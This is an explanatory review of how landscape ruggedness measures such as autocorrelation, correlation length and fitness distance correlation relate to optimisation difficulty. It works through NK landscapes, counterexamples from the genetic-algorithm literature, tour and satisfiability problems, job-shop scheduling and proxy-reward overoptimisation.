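# Do measures of landscape ruggedness predict how optimisation turns out? Evidence from evolutionary search, deep reinforcement learning and reward models

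## What ruggedness measures are and what counts as prediction

Optimisation is the search for the candidate solution with the best value of some objective function, such as the shortest route through a set of cities or the molecule that binds most tightly to a protein. There are usually too many candidates to check one by one, so an optimiser starts with one and makes small changes to move towards better values. Researchers often picture the problem as a landscape, in which each candidate is a place and its value is the height of the ground. In a smooth landscape, neighbouring candidates have similar values, and an optimiser that accepts only improvements makes steady progress. In a rugged landscape, values change irregularly between neighbours, and the same optimiser may soon stop at a local optimum, a candidate with no better neighbour even though a better candidate may exist elsewhere.

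The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the landscape picture in 1932 to explain how populations evolve. He later conceded that his two-dimensional drawing was "useless for mathematical purposes", according to Malan and Engelbrecht's *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes* (2013). The survey lists 22 later techniques, dating from 1987 to 2011, for describing landscapes numerically. If researchers could use such a measure to predict how far an optimiser would get, they might not need to do a computationally demanding run.

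Malan and Engelbrecht observe that later papers usually found counterexamples to early measures of problem difficulty. They also cite a proof by He and colleagues that no general measure of difficulty can be both predictive and quick to compute, unless certain classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different are equal. The proof concerns measures meant to work on all problems, so it leaves open whether a measure can predict a particular outcome for a particular optimiser on a limited family of problems.

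### The neighbourhood is part of the landscape

A landscape has three parts: a set of candidate solutions, a neighbourhood (the rule that fixes which candidates lie one step apart) and an objective function. Huang, Mao and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, apply this definition to the settings of computer programs. They note that performance can vary widely over all settings but hardly differ between neighbouring ones. A histogram of performance values therefore cannot show whether a landscape is rugged.

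Ruggedness depends on the moves available to the search as well as on the objective. In *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring*, Gasse, Heinen and colleagues (2026) prove several cases in which a richer set of moves removes local optima while the objective stays the same. One concerns graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. In a "crown graph" with two rows of five points, each point is linked to every point in the opposite row except the one facing it. If each facing pair has its own colour, the graph uses five colours, although two would be enough, one per row. Recolouring a single point doesn't help, because every point is linked to points of all four other colours.

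Suppose a move can also exchange the colours of two points. If the first point of the top row exchanges with the second point of the bottom row, the top row has two points of colour 2, the bottom row has two points of colour 1, and no linked points match. The remaining top points can then switch to colour 2 and the remaining bottom points to colour 1, one at a time, until the other three colours disappear. Gasse and colleagues accordingly classify crown graphs as multimodal under single repainting, meaning that some local optima are worse than the best solution. With exchanges allowed, the same graphs have a single peak, if colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as the same.

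The same is true of routes through cities. Brandt and Dieckmann (1999), in *Correlation Analysis of Fitness Landscapes*, took one map of 25 cities and varied a tour by swapping two cities, reversing a stretch of the tour, or moving one city to another position. The objective was always tour length, but each type of move defined a different landscape. A ruggedness measurement is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of moves, and it may not describe the landscape searched by an optimiser that uses different ones.

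### How researchers measure ruggedness

The most common statistic comes from Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and uncorrelated fitness landscapes and how to tell the difference*. Start at a random candidate, step to a random neighbour whether it is better or worse, and keep going, recording the values f₁, f₂, …, fₖ. The random-walk autocorrelation is the correlation between values s steps apart. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) writes the usual estimate as

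$$r(s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k-s}(f_i-\bar f)(f_{i+s}-\bar f)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average value. A result near 1 for a single step indicates smooth ground, and a result near 0 indicates rugged ground. Longer walks give better estimates, but one walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape is statistically isotropic, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes. Isotropic means that walks have the same statistics wherever they begin. If half the landscape is flat and half is jagged, the single number may describe neither half.

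Correlation length converts the autocorrelation into a number of steps, $\tau=-1/\ln r(1)$, assuming that correlation decays exponentially. It is roughly the distance over which values on a walk stay correlated with the starting value, so a short correlation length means a rugged landscape. Lipsitch's version, which Malan and Engelbrecht describe, has the same name but is calculated differently, so its results are not interchangeable with those from the formula. It compares 600 random points with mutants that differ from them by 1 to 30 changes, and takes the last number of changes before the correlation first drops to zero or below.

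A more direct approach is to count local optima. On a small problem, a computer can check every candidate against its neighbours. On a large one, researchers run a local search from many starting points and count the distinct places where it stops. *Comprehensive Feature-Based Landscape Analysis of Continuous and Constrained Optimization Problems* (Kerschke, 2017) presents flacco, a software package that does this for problems with continuous variables and clusters nearby stopping points before counting. The count is only a lower bound if some optima have such small catchment areas that no search ends there.

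Information content also starts from a walk. Mark each step as up, down or flat, where flat means a change smaller than some threshold, and look at successive pairs of steps. If $P_{pq}$ is the share of pairs in which a step of type p precedes a step of a different type q, the information content is

$$H=-\sum_{p\neq q}P_{pq}\log_6 P_{pq}$$

There are six such pairs, so H ranges from 0 for a steady climb to 1 when all six are equally common. H reflects the variety of pairs as much as roughness, so a perfect zigzag of ups and downs has an H of only 0.39.

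Dispersion measures the broad shape of the landscape. It is the average distance between the best points in a random sample, roughly the top tenth, minus the average distance between all the sampled points. A negative value means that the good solutions lie close together, and a positive value suggests that they occupy separate regions. A bowl-shaped landscape with fine ripples has many local optima but low dispersion, so dispersion and autocorrelation can give different results for the same problem without either being wrong.

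Sharpness describes a single point. It is the amount by which the objective changes when someone slightly perturbs the parameters there, for instance the largest change within a radius ρ,

$$S(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\,|f(\theta+\delta)-f(\theta)|$$

Some researchers use the average change over random perturbations instead. Both measures depend on the radius and on the units of the parameters.

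### A worked example: NK landscapes

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators devised NK landscapes, a family of artificial landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Each candidate is a string of N bits, and its value is the average of N contributions, one per bit. Each contribution depends on its own bit and K others, with a random value for each combination of those K + 1 bits. With K = 0, each bit has its own best setting, so the landscape has one peak. With K = N − 1, flipping any bit changes every contribution, so the values of neighbouring strings are unrelated.

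The autocorrelation follows from counting. Flipping one bit redraws, on average, K + 1 of the N contributions and leaves the rest alone, so

$$r(1)=1-\frac{K+1}{N}$$

For two strings that differ in d bits, the correlation is the probability that a contribution depends on none of those d bits. With N = 20 and K = 9, the correlation for two bits is 0.237, close to the 0.25 that exponential decay would give. Weinberger checked the theory on walks of 2,048 steps with N = 96. He measured correlation lengths of 25, 11 and 1.4 for K = 2, 8 and 48, where the formula gives about 31, 10 and 1.4 (he printed the formula's value for K = 8 as 11). He attributed the gap at K = 2 to approximations that fail when the correlation length is long.

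For N = 20 the figures are as follows.

| K | One-step autocorrelation | Correlation length | Expected number of local optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 8,666 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 49,932 |

The last column assumes that the bits form separate blocks of K + 1, and that bits interact only with others in the same block. Each block of m = K + 1 bits is then a random landscape. A given string in a block is fitter than all m of its neighbours with probability 1/(m + 1), so the expected number of local optima per block is 2ᵐ/(m + 1). Multiplying the expected numbers for all the blocks gives the total. For K = 19 there is one block of 20 bits, so the total is 2²⁰/21.

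Changing the wiring changes the last column but not the two middle columns. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) shows that for all wirings of Kauffman's original kind, N and K alone determine the correlation function. The number of local optima also depends on which bits interact, although Kauffman and Weinberger had both believed that the wiring hardly mattered. At large K, the number of optima grows with N at the same rate whether bits interact in blocks or with adjacent bits, but at a different rate when they interact with randomly chosen bits. Two landscapes can therefore have the same correlation length but different numbers of local optima.

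The number of optima is not a reliable guide to difficulty either. Malan and Engelbrecht report that Horn and Goldberg described problems with a single optimum that are hard for a genetic algorithm (an optimiser that breeds new candidates from the better old ones) because the path to the optimum is extremely long. Horn and Goldberg also described problems with as many optima as possible that are easy for it. Brandt and Dieckmann cite work by Barnett showing that flat regions, large networks of equally good neighbours along which a population can drift, need not change the autocorrelation at all. Ruggedness and difficulty are separate quantities, and only experiments can establish how closely they are related. The same is true of fitness distance correlation, a later measure that relates a solution's value to its distance from the nearest global optimum.

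### Gold reward, proxy reward and expected return

In AI training, the word "landscape" can refer to three different objects. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions or, in a language model, for producing responses. The reward people care about is often too expensive to collect in bulk, so developers optimise a proxy reward instead. The proxy may be a reward model fitted to human judgements about which of two responses is better, or scores from an AI judge. In experiments, researchers treat a more trusted reward as the truth and call it the gold reward. Overoptimisation is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

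The gold reward R*(x), as a function of the solution x, forms one landscape. The proxy reward R(x) forms another over the same solutions. In both, the neighbours of a response are the responses that differ from it by a small edit. The return landscape lies over different ground altogether: it is the expected return

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x)]$$

as a function of the policy's parameters θ, where the neighbours of a policy are policies with slightly different parameters. Training by gradients moves through the return landscape. Drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward searches the proxy landscape and leaves the parameters where they were.

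These landscapes can differ greatly, as the NK case with N = 20 and K = 19 shows. If the reward is the NK value and the policy sets each bit to 1 with its own probability, the expected return is a polynomial in the 20 probabilities. A tiny change in them therefore makes only a tiny change in return, even though the reward has a one-step autocorrelation of zero. However, for a policy that always produces one string, the slope of the return towards flipping a bit equals the difference in reward between that string and the one with the bit flipped. Every string that no neighbour improves on is therefore also a peak of the return landscape. This problem is smooth when measured by sharpness in the parameters, but very rugged when measured by the number of optima.

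The relation between proxy and gold rewards is looser still. If a reward model rewards length alone, while readers like answers of up to a page and dislike longer ones, the proxy is perfectly smooth, and an optimiser will keep lengthening answers past one page, where the gold reward starts to fall. A measurement on the proxy may well forecast how fast the proxy rises, but it can forecast overoptimisation only if it is also informative about the error R − R*, which the definition of ruggedness does not guarantee.

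### Forecasts, concurrent signals and interventions

Authors use the word "predict" for several kinds of evidence. In the strict sense, a measure predicts an outcome if it is taken before optimisation begins and its forecast is more accurate than an easily computed baseline on cases not used to fit it.

The field has long distinguished measures taken before the optimiser runs from those that require running it. Malan and Engelbrecht's survey leaves out the second kind, including Kauffman and Levin's adaptive walks, which measure ruggedness by the number of steps a hill climber takes before it stops. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between features computed from a sample taken in advance and "trajectory features", which are computed from the candidates the optimiser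 visits.

Testing a measure on unseen problems guards against chance correlations, which are very likely when a researcher tries twenty statistics on fifteen problems. Success on a new kind of problem is stronger evidence than success on a shifted copy of a familiar one.

The baseline keeps the comparison honest. If y is the outcome in an unseen case, ŷ the forecast and b the baseline's guess, the skill of the forecast is

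$$1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-b)^2}$$

and it is positive only if the measure adds something. The baseline might be the average outcome in earlier cases, or a forecast from the size of the problem alone. Cost belongs in the comparison as well. Kerschke reports that 50 sampled points per variable can suffice to describe some properties of a landscape, which comes to 500 evaluations for a problem with ten variables. An optimiser could have spent those evaluations on the search itself, and Kerschke concedes that it is sometimes feasible simply to run every algorithm on every problem.

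A concurrent signal changes alongside the outcome during a run. It can be useful as an alarm or for adjusting the optimiser during the run, but two quantities that both drift during training will correlate strongly even if neither helps predict the other. To test for prediction, we can check whether the signal at step 1,000 improves a forecast of the outcome at step 2,000 that already uses the outcome at step 1,000. If it does so on new runs, with any alarm threshold fixed beforehand, it counts as a predictor of the rest of the run.

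An intervention changes the landscape and then compares results. Allowing exchanges in the colouring problem is one example, and smoothing a reward before training would be another. If results improve, that is some evidence that the landscape's shape matters, but interventions usually change other things too. Exchanges, for instance, also give the optimiser more moves to choose from. Even an intervention that changed only the shape would not show that measuring ruggedness could have predicted which of several unmodified problems would go badly. A measure can also predict well without being a cause. If larger problems are both more rugged and harder, ruggedness will predict difficulty across problems of different sizes, even if it doesn't among problems of the same size.

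## Fitness distance correlation and genetic algorithms

The candidates in a genetic algorithm's population are usually strings of bits. The algorithm creates new candidates by mutation, which flips individual bits, and by crossover, which combines parts of two existing strings. In 1995 Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a single number, fitness distance correlation (FDC), to predict which problems a genetic algorithm could solve easily.

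The idea came from older search programs in artificial intelligence, which used a heuristic function to estimate how far each position lay from the goal. Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, asked how well the fitness (the objective value) of a candidate could serve as such an estimate. For a sample of n candidates with fitness fᵢ and distance dᵢ to the nearest global optimum, the correlation is

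$$\mathrm{FDC}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_D}$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar d$ are the averages and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviations. For bit strings, the distance is normally the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ.

When higher fitness is better, the ideal FDC is −1, because fitness then rises steadily as the optimum gets closer. Jones called a problem easy if its FDC was −0.15 or lower, misleading if it was 0.15 or higher, and difficult in between. He set these thresholds empirically, according to *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance* (Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues, 2010). The signs swap when lower fitness is better, which can cause confusion. For example, *Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients for measuring problem difficulty* (2022) describes a strongly negative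 FDC as a sign of a hard problem.

Two small examples show the extremes. If fitness is the number of 1s in a string, the optimum is all 1s and the FDC is exactly −1. If fitness is instead the number of 0s in a ten-bit string, except that the all-1s string has a fitness of 11, the optimum is still all 1s but the FDC is 0.98. Almost every improvement then leads away from the optimum, so a hill climber will nearly always end at all 0s.

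### The evidence from 1995

In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, Jones and Forrest (1995) compared FDC with the behaviour of genetic algorithms on well-studied problems. Some of these were "deceptive", meaning that the short bit patterns with the best average fitness do not occur in the optimum. FDC correctly classified some deceptive problems that were easy in practice and some non-deceptive ones that were hard. Deception, a popular explanation of difficulty, did not account for these cases.

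FDC also indicated when Gray coding would work better than binary coding. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving from one to the other takes four bit flips. In Gray code, neighbouring whole numbers differ by only one bit, so 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. The choice of code changes the distances between solutions and therefore the FDC. FDC was consistent with results on the Tanese functions and the royal road functions, two families of test problems on which genetic algorithms had done unexpectedly badly.

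These results covered more kinds of problem than most earlier explanations of difficulty. However, researchers already knew how the algorithms behaved on these problems, and the threshold was chosen empirically, so an independent test needs new problems. FDC also sorts problems into only three classes and does not predict how many evaluations a run will need.

A more basic limitation is that calculating FDC requires knowing the global optimum. Jones and Forrest restrict their claim to problems with known global maxima, and *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* states that FDC is therefore not a predictive measure. That study still used FDC, but to assess how easily a search could reach good solutions that were already known. On a new problem, one could substitute the best solution found so far, but the result would indicate how easily a search could reach that solution,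 which may be far from the global optimum. Galván-López and colleagues point to the negative slope coefficient, a later statistic that Vanneschi and colleagues developed partly to remove this requirement.

### Altenberg's switch-counting function

Jones found the success of FDC "encouraging and alarming", because Hamming distance does not depend on how a genetic algorithm produces new candidates. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, considered whether this success might be a coincidence of the problems Jones had chosen. To test this, he looked for a function that crossover could optimise even though its fitness had no relationship to Hamming distance.

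His function penalises switches, places in a string where a 0 stands next to a 1. The string 00001111 has one switch and 01010101 has seven. Reversing every bit of a string gives its complement, which has the same number of switches and therefore the same fitness. If the original string differs from all 1s in d of its N positions, the complement differs in N − d. The average distance is N/2, so the pair contributes

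$$(f-\bar f)\left(d-\tfrac N2\right)+(f-\bar f)\left(N-d-\tfrac N2\right)=0$$

to the sum in the numerator of the FDC. Every string has exactly one complement, so the whole sum is zero.

This argument works only if the all-1s string is the sole global optimum. The all-0s string has no switches either, and FDC uses the distance to the nearest optimum. With two optima, that distance is the smaller of d and N − d, which is the same for a string and its complement, so their contributions no longer cancel. For a plain count of switches in 64-bit strings, the FDC is then about −0.165, just inside Jones's "easy" class. Altenberg avoids the problem by lowering the fitness of the all-0s string. Changing one string out of 2⁶⁴ leaves the single-optimum FDC at practically zero, so his counterexample still holds. However, breaking a tie between two strings is enough to move the plain switch count from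 "easy" to "difficult", which is a weakness in the measure.

Jones had recommended looking at a scatter plot of fitness against distance whenever the FDC was close to zero, so Altenberg had to remove any visible pattern as well. Strings close to all 1s or all 0s cannot have many switches, and a string at distance d has 2d(N − d)/N of them on average. He divided by that average. For a string with S switches, other than the two uniform strings, the fitness is

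$$f=\max\left(1-\frac{S\,N}{2d(N-d)},\;0\right)$$

He plotted 40,000 random 64-bit strings, then 500,000 strings from a genetic algorithm run, and saw no structure that might guide a search by Hamming distance.

Crossover solves the problem because it can join long runs of identical bits. Single-point crossover cuts two parents at the same place and exchanges their tails. Cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle gives 11111111 and 00000000. Only the join at the cut is new, so most of the parents' runs survive. Selection favours strings with fewer switches between 0 and 1, and later crossovers merge their runs into longer ones.

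Altenberg ran a genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation 200 times for each string length.

| Bits | Population | Runs that found the optimum | Mean evaluations in successful runs | Share of all strings evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,000 | 100% | 56,300 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 93% | 164,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 41% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Most runs failed at 50 bits, usually because every string in the population shared the same wrong value at some position, which crossover alone cannot correct. Altenberg calls the function easy by comparison with random search. That is a lenient standard, but the genetic algorithm still meets it when the failed runs are counted. He stopped each run after at most two million evaluations, so repeating runs until one succeeded would take fewer than four million on average. Random search would need to check about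 half of the 10¹⁵ possible strings.

The result reverses when mutation is the only operator. At 64 bits, a string with 32 zeros followed by 32 ones has a fitness of 0.969, while strings one flip away from the optimum, all 1s, have a fitness of 0 or 0.492. A population that has reached such a second-best string would have to pass through much worse ones to reach the optimum. Altenberg's mutation-only algorithm found these second-best strings in 100% of runs at 24 bits and 82.5% at 40 bits, but never found the optimum. The function and its FDC are the same in both experiments, so no threshold on Hamming-distance FDC could have predicted both outcomes.

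Jones had suggested basing the distance on the operator that the algorithm uses. Altenberg tried this with the number of switches, which equals the fewest crossovers needed to turn a string and its complement into the optimum and its complement. Fitness and this distance had a clear negative correlation, which correctly indicates an easy problem. This is only modest support for the method, because he had built the fitness function from the same distance. He got a similar result with a second distance, measured by applying crossover backwards from the optimum and counting generations. Both distances can be calculated only if the optimum is known.

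He also measured evolvability, the chance that offspring are fitter than their parents. It stayed high under crossover as fitness rose, which is consistent with the algorithm's success. But he had to collect the data during runs of the genetic algorithm, so the measure could not predict the outcome in advance, and he acknowledges that the analysis is computationally no simpler than the search itself.

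### Ridge functions

Altenberg's function has an FDC near zero, where Jones had already advised caution. Altenberg left open whether strongly positive or negative values could also mislead. Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998), in *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*, showed that strongly positive values can. They described a class of functions that are highly misleading according to their FDC, and found that both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber easily optimised every one they tested.

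A ridge is a narrow path of good solutions through a landscape where fitness otherwise rises away from the optimum. For example, the ridge could be the N-bit strings in which all the 1s come before all the 0s, which for four bits are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. A string on the ridge has a fitness of N plus its number of 1s, and any other string has a fitness of N minus its number of 1s. The optimum is all 1s.

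Away from the ridge, fitness rises with distance from the optimum. Only 21 of the more than one million 20-bit strings are on the ridge, so the FDC is 0.999. A hill climber starting at a random string follows this slope away from the optimum, removing 1s until it reaches the ridge, at all 0s if not before. It then adds 1s one at a time along the ridge and reaches the optimum after at most 20 more improvements.

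The scatter plot doesn't help either. Quick and colleagues found that very many functions have the same plot as a ridge function, and that most of them are not simple to optimise. In the example, we could keep all 0s and all 1s on the ridge but replace each string between them with another that has the same number of 1s, choosing the replacements so that no two are neighbours. The plot would have the same points, but the path would be broken and a hill climber would usually get stuck.

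Some algebra explains both counterexamples. Over all strings of N bits, with a single optimum, the FDC is equal to

$$\mathrm{FDC}=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i}{\sqrt N\,\sigma_F}$$

where aᵢ is half the difference between the average fitness of strings whose bit i matches the optimum and the average fitness of strings whose bit i does not. The numerator contains only the average effects of single bits, while interactions between bits enter only through the overall spread of fitness. In Altenberg's function, the average effects are practically zero. In the ridge example they point the wrong way, and 21 strings are too few to change an average over a million. Chicano and Alba (2012), in *Exact Computation of the Fitness-Distance Correlation for Pseudoboolean Functions*, derived closed-form expressions for this setting and concluded that their theoretical results cast doubt on FDC as a measure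 of difficulty.

FDC is still popular. *Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients for measuring problem difficulty* calls it the most commonly used measure of difficulty, and Galván-López and colleagues, who also describe its weaknesses, refer to a large body of work that has applied it successfully. A possible reason, based on the algebra, is that FDC should work well when single bits have strong average effects that a search can follow. The counterexamples show that this condition can fail, but not how often it fails on problems that people want to solve.

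### Why no universal cheap measure exists

Other measures have similar failures. Jansen's *On Classifications of Fitness Functions* gives shortcomings and counterexamples for several well-known approaches, including measures of how strongly bits interact. Each counterexample applies to one measure, so a better measure might avoid them all. *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (He, Reeves, Witt and Yao, 2007) addresses that possibility. It contains the proof, mentioned earlier, that no general measure of difficulty can be both predictive and computable in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result depends on standard assumptions of complexity theory and covers approximate measures as well as exact ones.

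One example starts with a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that can tell, for every such formula, whether some setting of the variables makes it true, and most theorists believe that none exists. We can turn this into an optimisation problem over strings of 2n bits, where the first n bits are the settings and the last n are padding. Fitness is the number of 1s, except that a string has a fitness of 2n + 1 if its settings make the formula true and its padding is all 0s.

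If no setting makes the formula true, the exception never applies, and a hill climber reaches the optimum, all 1s, in at most 2n improvements. If some setting makes it true, every optimum has padding of all 0s, and a hill climber from a random start will almost certainly move away from that padding and stop at all 1s. A measure that was quick to compute and could always distinguish the easy case from the hard one could therefore be used to tell whether the formula had a solution. Even a rough measure would be enough, because the climber either succeeds quickly or almost never succeeds.

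FDC can give the right answer here, but only with information that a forecaster would not have. If exactly one setting of the variables makes the formula true, and half the variables are true in that setting, the FDC is very close to 0.5, which correctly marks the problem as misleading. But calculating the FDC requires the optimum, and the first half of the optimum is the solution to the formula. Without the optimum, fitness in a random sample of strings would almost always look like a plain count of 1s, whether or not the formula had a solution.

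The theorem allows for a quickly computed measure that works on most of the problems in some practical collection, or on every member of a restricted class. For example, if fitness is known to be a weighted sum of the bits, flipping each bit once reveals its weight, and a hill climber is certain to succeed. But the theorem does not guarantee that a given restricted class has a useful measure, so researchers have to show this for each class, whether they use correlation length on families of random landscapes or combine many landscape features in a statistical model.

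## Correlation length, local optima and the cost of local search

Unlike FDC, correlation length can be calculated without knowing the optimum. It can be estimated from a random walk, and some problems have an exact formula. However, these formulas show that correlation length often depends only on the size of the problem and the type of move. In those cases, it can help someone choose between types of move, but it cannot distinguish an easy instance (one particular map of cities, say) from a hard one of the same size.

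### Tours and logical formulas

Take a tour of n cities, with the same distance in both directions between any two, and reverse a stretch of it. The reversal removes two links from the tour and adds two others. There are n(n − 3)/2 possible reversals. Each link in the tour disappears in n − 3 of them, and each link outside the tour appears in exactly two. If f is the length of the current tour and $\bar f$ the average length of all tours, adding up these changes gives the expected length f′ after a random reversal:

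$$\mathbb{E}[f']-\bar f=\left(1-\frac{2(n-1)}{n(n-3)}\right)(f-\bar f)$$

The factor in brackets is the one-step autocorrelation, and it does not depend on the distances between cities. For 25 cities it is 0.913, so the correlation length is about 11 steps on every map. If the move swaps two cities instead, the same kind of count gives an autocorrelation of 1 − 4/n, which is 0.84 for 25 cities, and a correlation length of about 6 steps. Swapping two cities usually replaces four links rather than two, so it makes the landscape more rugged.

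In *The Landscape of the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Stadler and Schnabl (1992) found that tour lengths along a random walk behave like a first-order autoregressive process in symmetric problems, where distance doesn't depend on direction. At each step, the tour length keeps a fixed fraction of its deviation from the average and a random change is added, so the correlation decays exponentially. In asymmetric problems, they found that there can also be a purely random component. This is probably because reversing a section of the tour also reverses the direction of travel along every link inside it, which can change the lengths of all those links at once.

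Two maps can have the same correlation length but differ in how reliably a hill climber finds the shortest tour. Suppose all 25 cities lie on a circle. Whenever two links of a tour cross, reversing the stretch of tour between them replaces them with two that do not cross each other, and this always shortens the tour. The only tour without crossings goes round the circle, and it is the shortest, so a hill climber that uses reversals always reaches it. If the 25 cities lie at random places instead, the correlation length is 11 steps, the same as for the circle, but the hill climber will usually stop at a tour that is not the shortest.

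Satisfiability problems are similar. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the goal in the MAX-SAT version is to find the true-or-false settings that satisfy as many clauses as possible. *A polynomial time computation of the exact correlation structure of k-satisfiability landscapes* (Sutton, Whitley and Howe, 2009) shows how to compute the exact correlation length of any formula with k variables per clause in polynomial time. The measure therefore takes little compute, but on random formulas it provides little information about the instance.

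To see why, we can split the effect of a three-variable clause into seven parts with equal variance. Three depend on one variable each, three on a pair and one on all three. Flipping one of the n variables reverses a part that depends on j variables with probability j/n, which lowers its correlation by 2j/n on average. The average of j over the seven parts is 12/7, so for random clauses

$$r(1)\approx 1-\frac{24}{7n}$$

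The correlation length does not depend on the number of clauses. With 100 variables, it is about 29 steps whether the formula has 200 clauses or 800, and individual random formulas typically differ from this by only two or three per cent. But a formula with 200 clauses usually has a huge number of variable settings that satisfy every clause, while one with 800 almost never has any.

Watson, Beck and colleagues, in *Toward an Understanding of Local Search Cost in Job-Shop Scheduling*, argue that the dominant measures of difficulty cannot explain large differences in search effort between instances of the same size. Their example is correlation length, which they say depends strictly on problem size. This is exactly true of correlation length for symmetric tours and nearly true for random formulas.

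### Why counting optima is not enough

The number of local optima does vary between instances of the same size, so it might be a better predictor. Rana, in *Examining the role of local optima and schema processing in genetic search*, argues that it greatly affects methods that search the immediate neighbourhood of a single point. A genetic algorithm, by contrast, has a neighbourhood that changes with its population. Malan and Engelbrecht report Rana's finding that the number of optima did not always affect genetic algorithms, but that local optima with high fitness caused problems, particularly if they had large basins of attraction. An optimum's basin is the set of starting points from which a local search ends there.

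Horn and Goldberg's long paths show that a problem can be hard with only one optimum. For three bits, the strings 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 form a path that changes one bit at a time, and no two strings on it are neighbours unless one directly follows the other. The path for strings two bits longer consists of the old path with 00 in front of every string, a single linking string that starts with 01, and the old path in reverse with 11 in front of every string. The path more than doubles in length with every two bits, and at 61 bits it has 3.2 billion strings.

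Fitness off the path is the number of 0s, which leads a climber towards the start of the path at all 0s. Every string on the path is fitter than any string off it, and fitness rises by a tiny amount with each step along the path. The end of the path is therefore the only local optimum, but a climber that starts at all 0s and flips one bit at a time needs 3.2 billion steps to reach it. The path contains only about one string in 700 million, so a random walk would almost certainly miss it and give the same correlation length as on a plain count of 0s, which the climber can solve in at most 61 steps.

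The difficulty also depends on which moves the climber can make. The optimum is the last string on the path, 11 followed by 59 zeros, which is two flips from the start. A climber that can flip two bits at once and always takes the best neighbour reaches it in one step.

In Horn and Goldberg's easy problem with many optima, fitness was the number of 1s in a string, with "bumps" added. In a simple 20-bit version, fitness is the number of 1s, plus 2 if that number is even. Every string with an even number of 1s is then fitter than all its neighbours, so half of all the strings, 524,288, are local optima. This is the maximum possible, because two neighbours cannot each be fitter than the other. The correlation length is under two steps.

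A hill climber that flips one bit at a time gets stuck here almost immediately. A climber that can flip two bits at once and moves to the best neighbour reaches all 1s in at most ten steps, because strings with more 1s are still fitter over distances longer than one flip. A genetic algorithm can use the same trend.

Even for a strict hill climber, the size of the basins matters more than the number of optima. If a fraction p of random starting points leads to the global optimum, a climber restarted at random needs 1/p attempts on average to reach it. It needs only two attempts on average in a landscape with a thousand optima if half of the starting points are in the best one's basin, but a million in a landscape with two optima if the better one's basin contains a millionth of them. According to Malan and Engelbrecht, Kallel and colleagues confirmed that having many optima is neither necessary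 nor sufficient to make a landscape difficult, for hill climbers as well as genetic algorithms.

### Tabu search on job-shop scheduling

These examples are artificial, and a measure that fails on them can still be useful on ordinary problems. The most thorough test comes from job-shop scheduling. Each job must go through every machine in a given order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A schedule amounts to an order of jobs on each machine.

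Watson, Beck and colleagues studied tabu search, one of the most effective methods for this problem. At each step it moves to the best schedule it can reach by swapping two neighbouring operations, even if that schedule is worse than the current one. It then cannot undo that swap for some steps, which keeps it from returning straight to the local optimum it has just left. They defined search cost as the median number of steps to an optimal schedule over 1,000 runs. To calculate the features, they had to list every optimal schedule, which limited them to problems with six jobs on four or six machines. The experiments covered more than 4,000 instances and took about eight months of processor time.

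One feature was the number of optimal schedules, and another was the average distance from a local optimum to the nearest optimal schedule. The distance between two schedules is the number of pairs of jobs that they order differently on some machine. They grouped the instances by "backbone size", the fraction of these pairwise orderings that are the same in every optimal schedule. The table gives the results for six jobs and six machines. In the "workflow" instances in the last column, every job must finish on one half of the machines before it starts on the other half.

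| Backbone size | Mean search cost, random instances | Correlation of log cost with log number of optimal schedules, random | Correlation of log cost with distance to optimum, random | Correlation of log cost with distance to optimum, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | −0.73 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 33 | −0.49 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 53 | −0.38 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 84 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
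| 0.9 | 515 | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

Distance predicts the number of search steps much better than the number of optimal schedules does, but both predict it less well as the problems get harder. The near-perfect correlation in the first row comes from instances that tabu search solves in about eight steps, and such instances are very rare at this size. Most random instances with six jobs and six machines have a backbone of around 0.9, where distance accounts for about 42% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of steps. For workflow instances with the same backbone, which take about ten times as many steps to solve, it accounts for less than 1%.

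Follow-up experiments suggested two reasons for the failure on workflow instances. Some instances had many more routes to particular suboptimal schedules than to optimal ones, and others had clusters of optimal schedules that were far apart. Real scheduling problems usually have some structure of this kind, so the good results on random instances may not hold for them.

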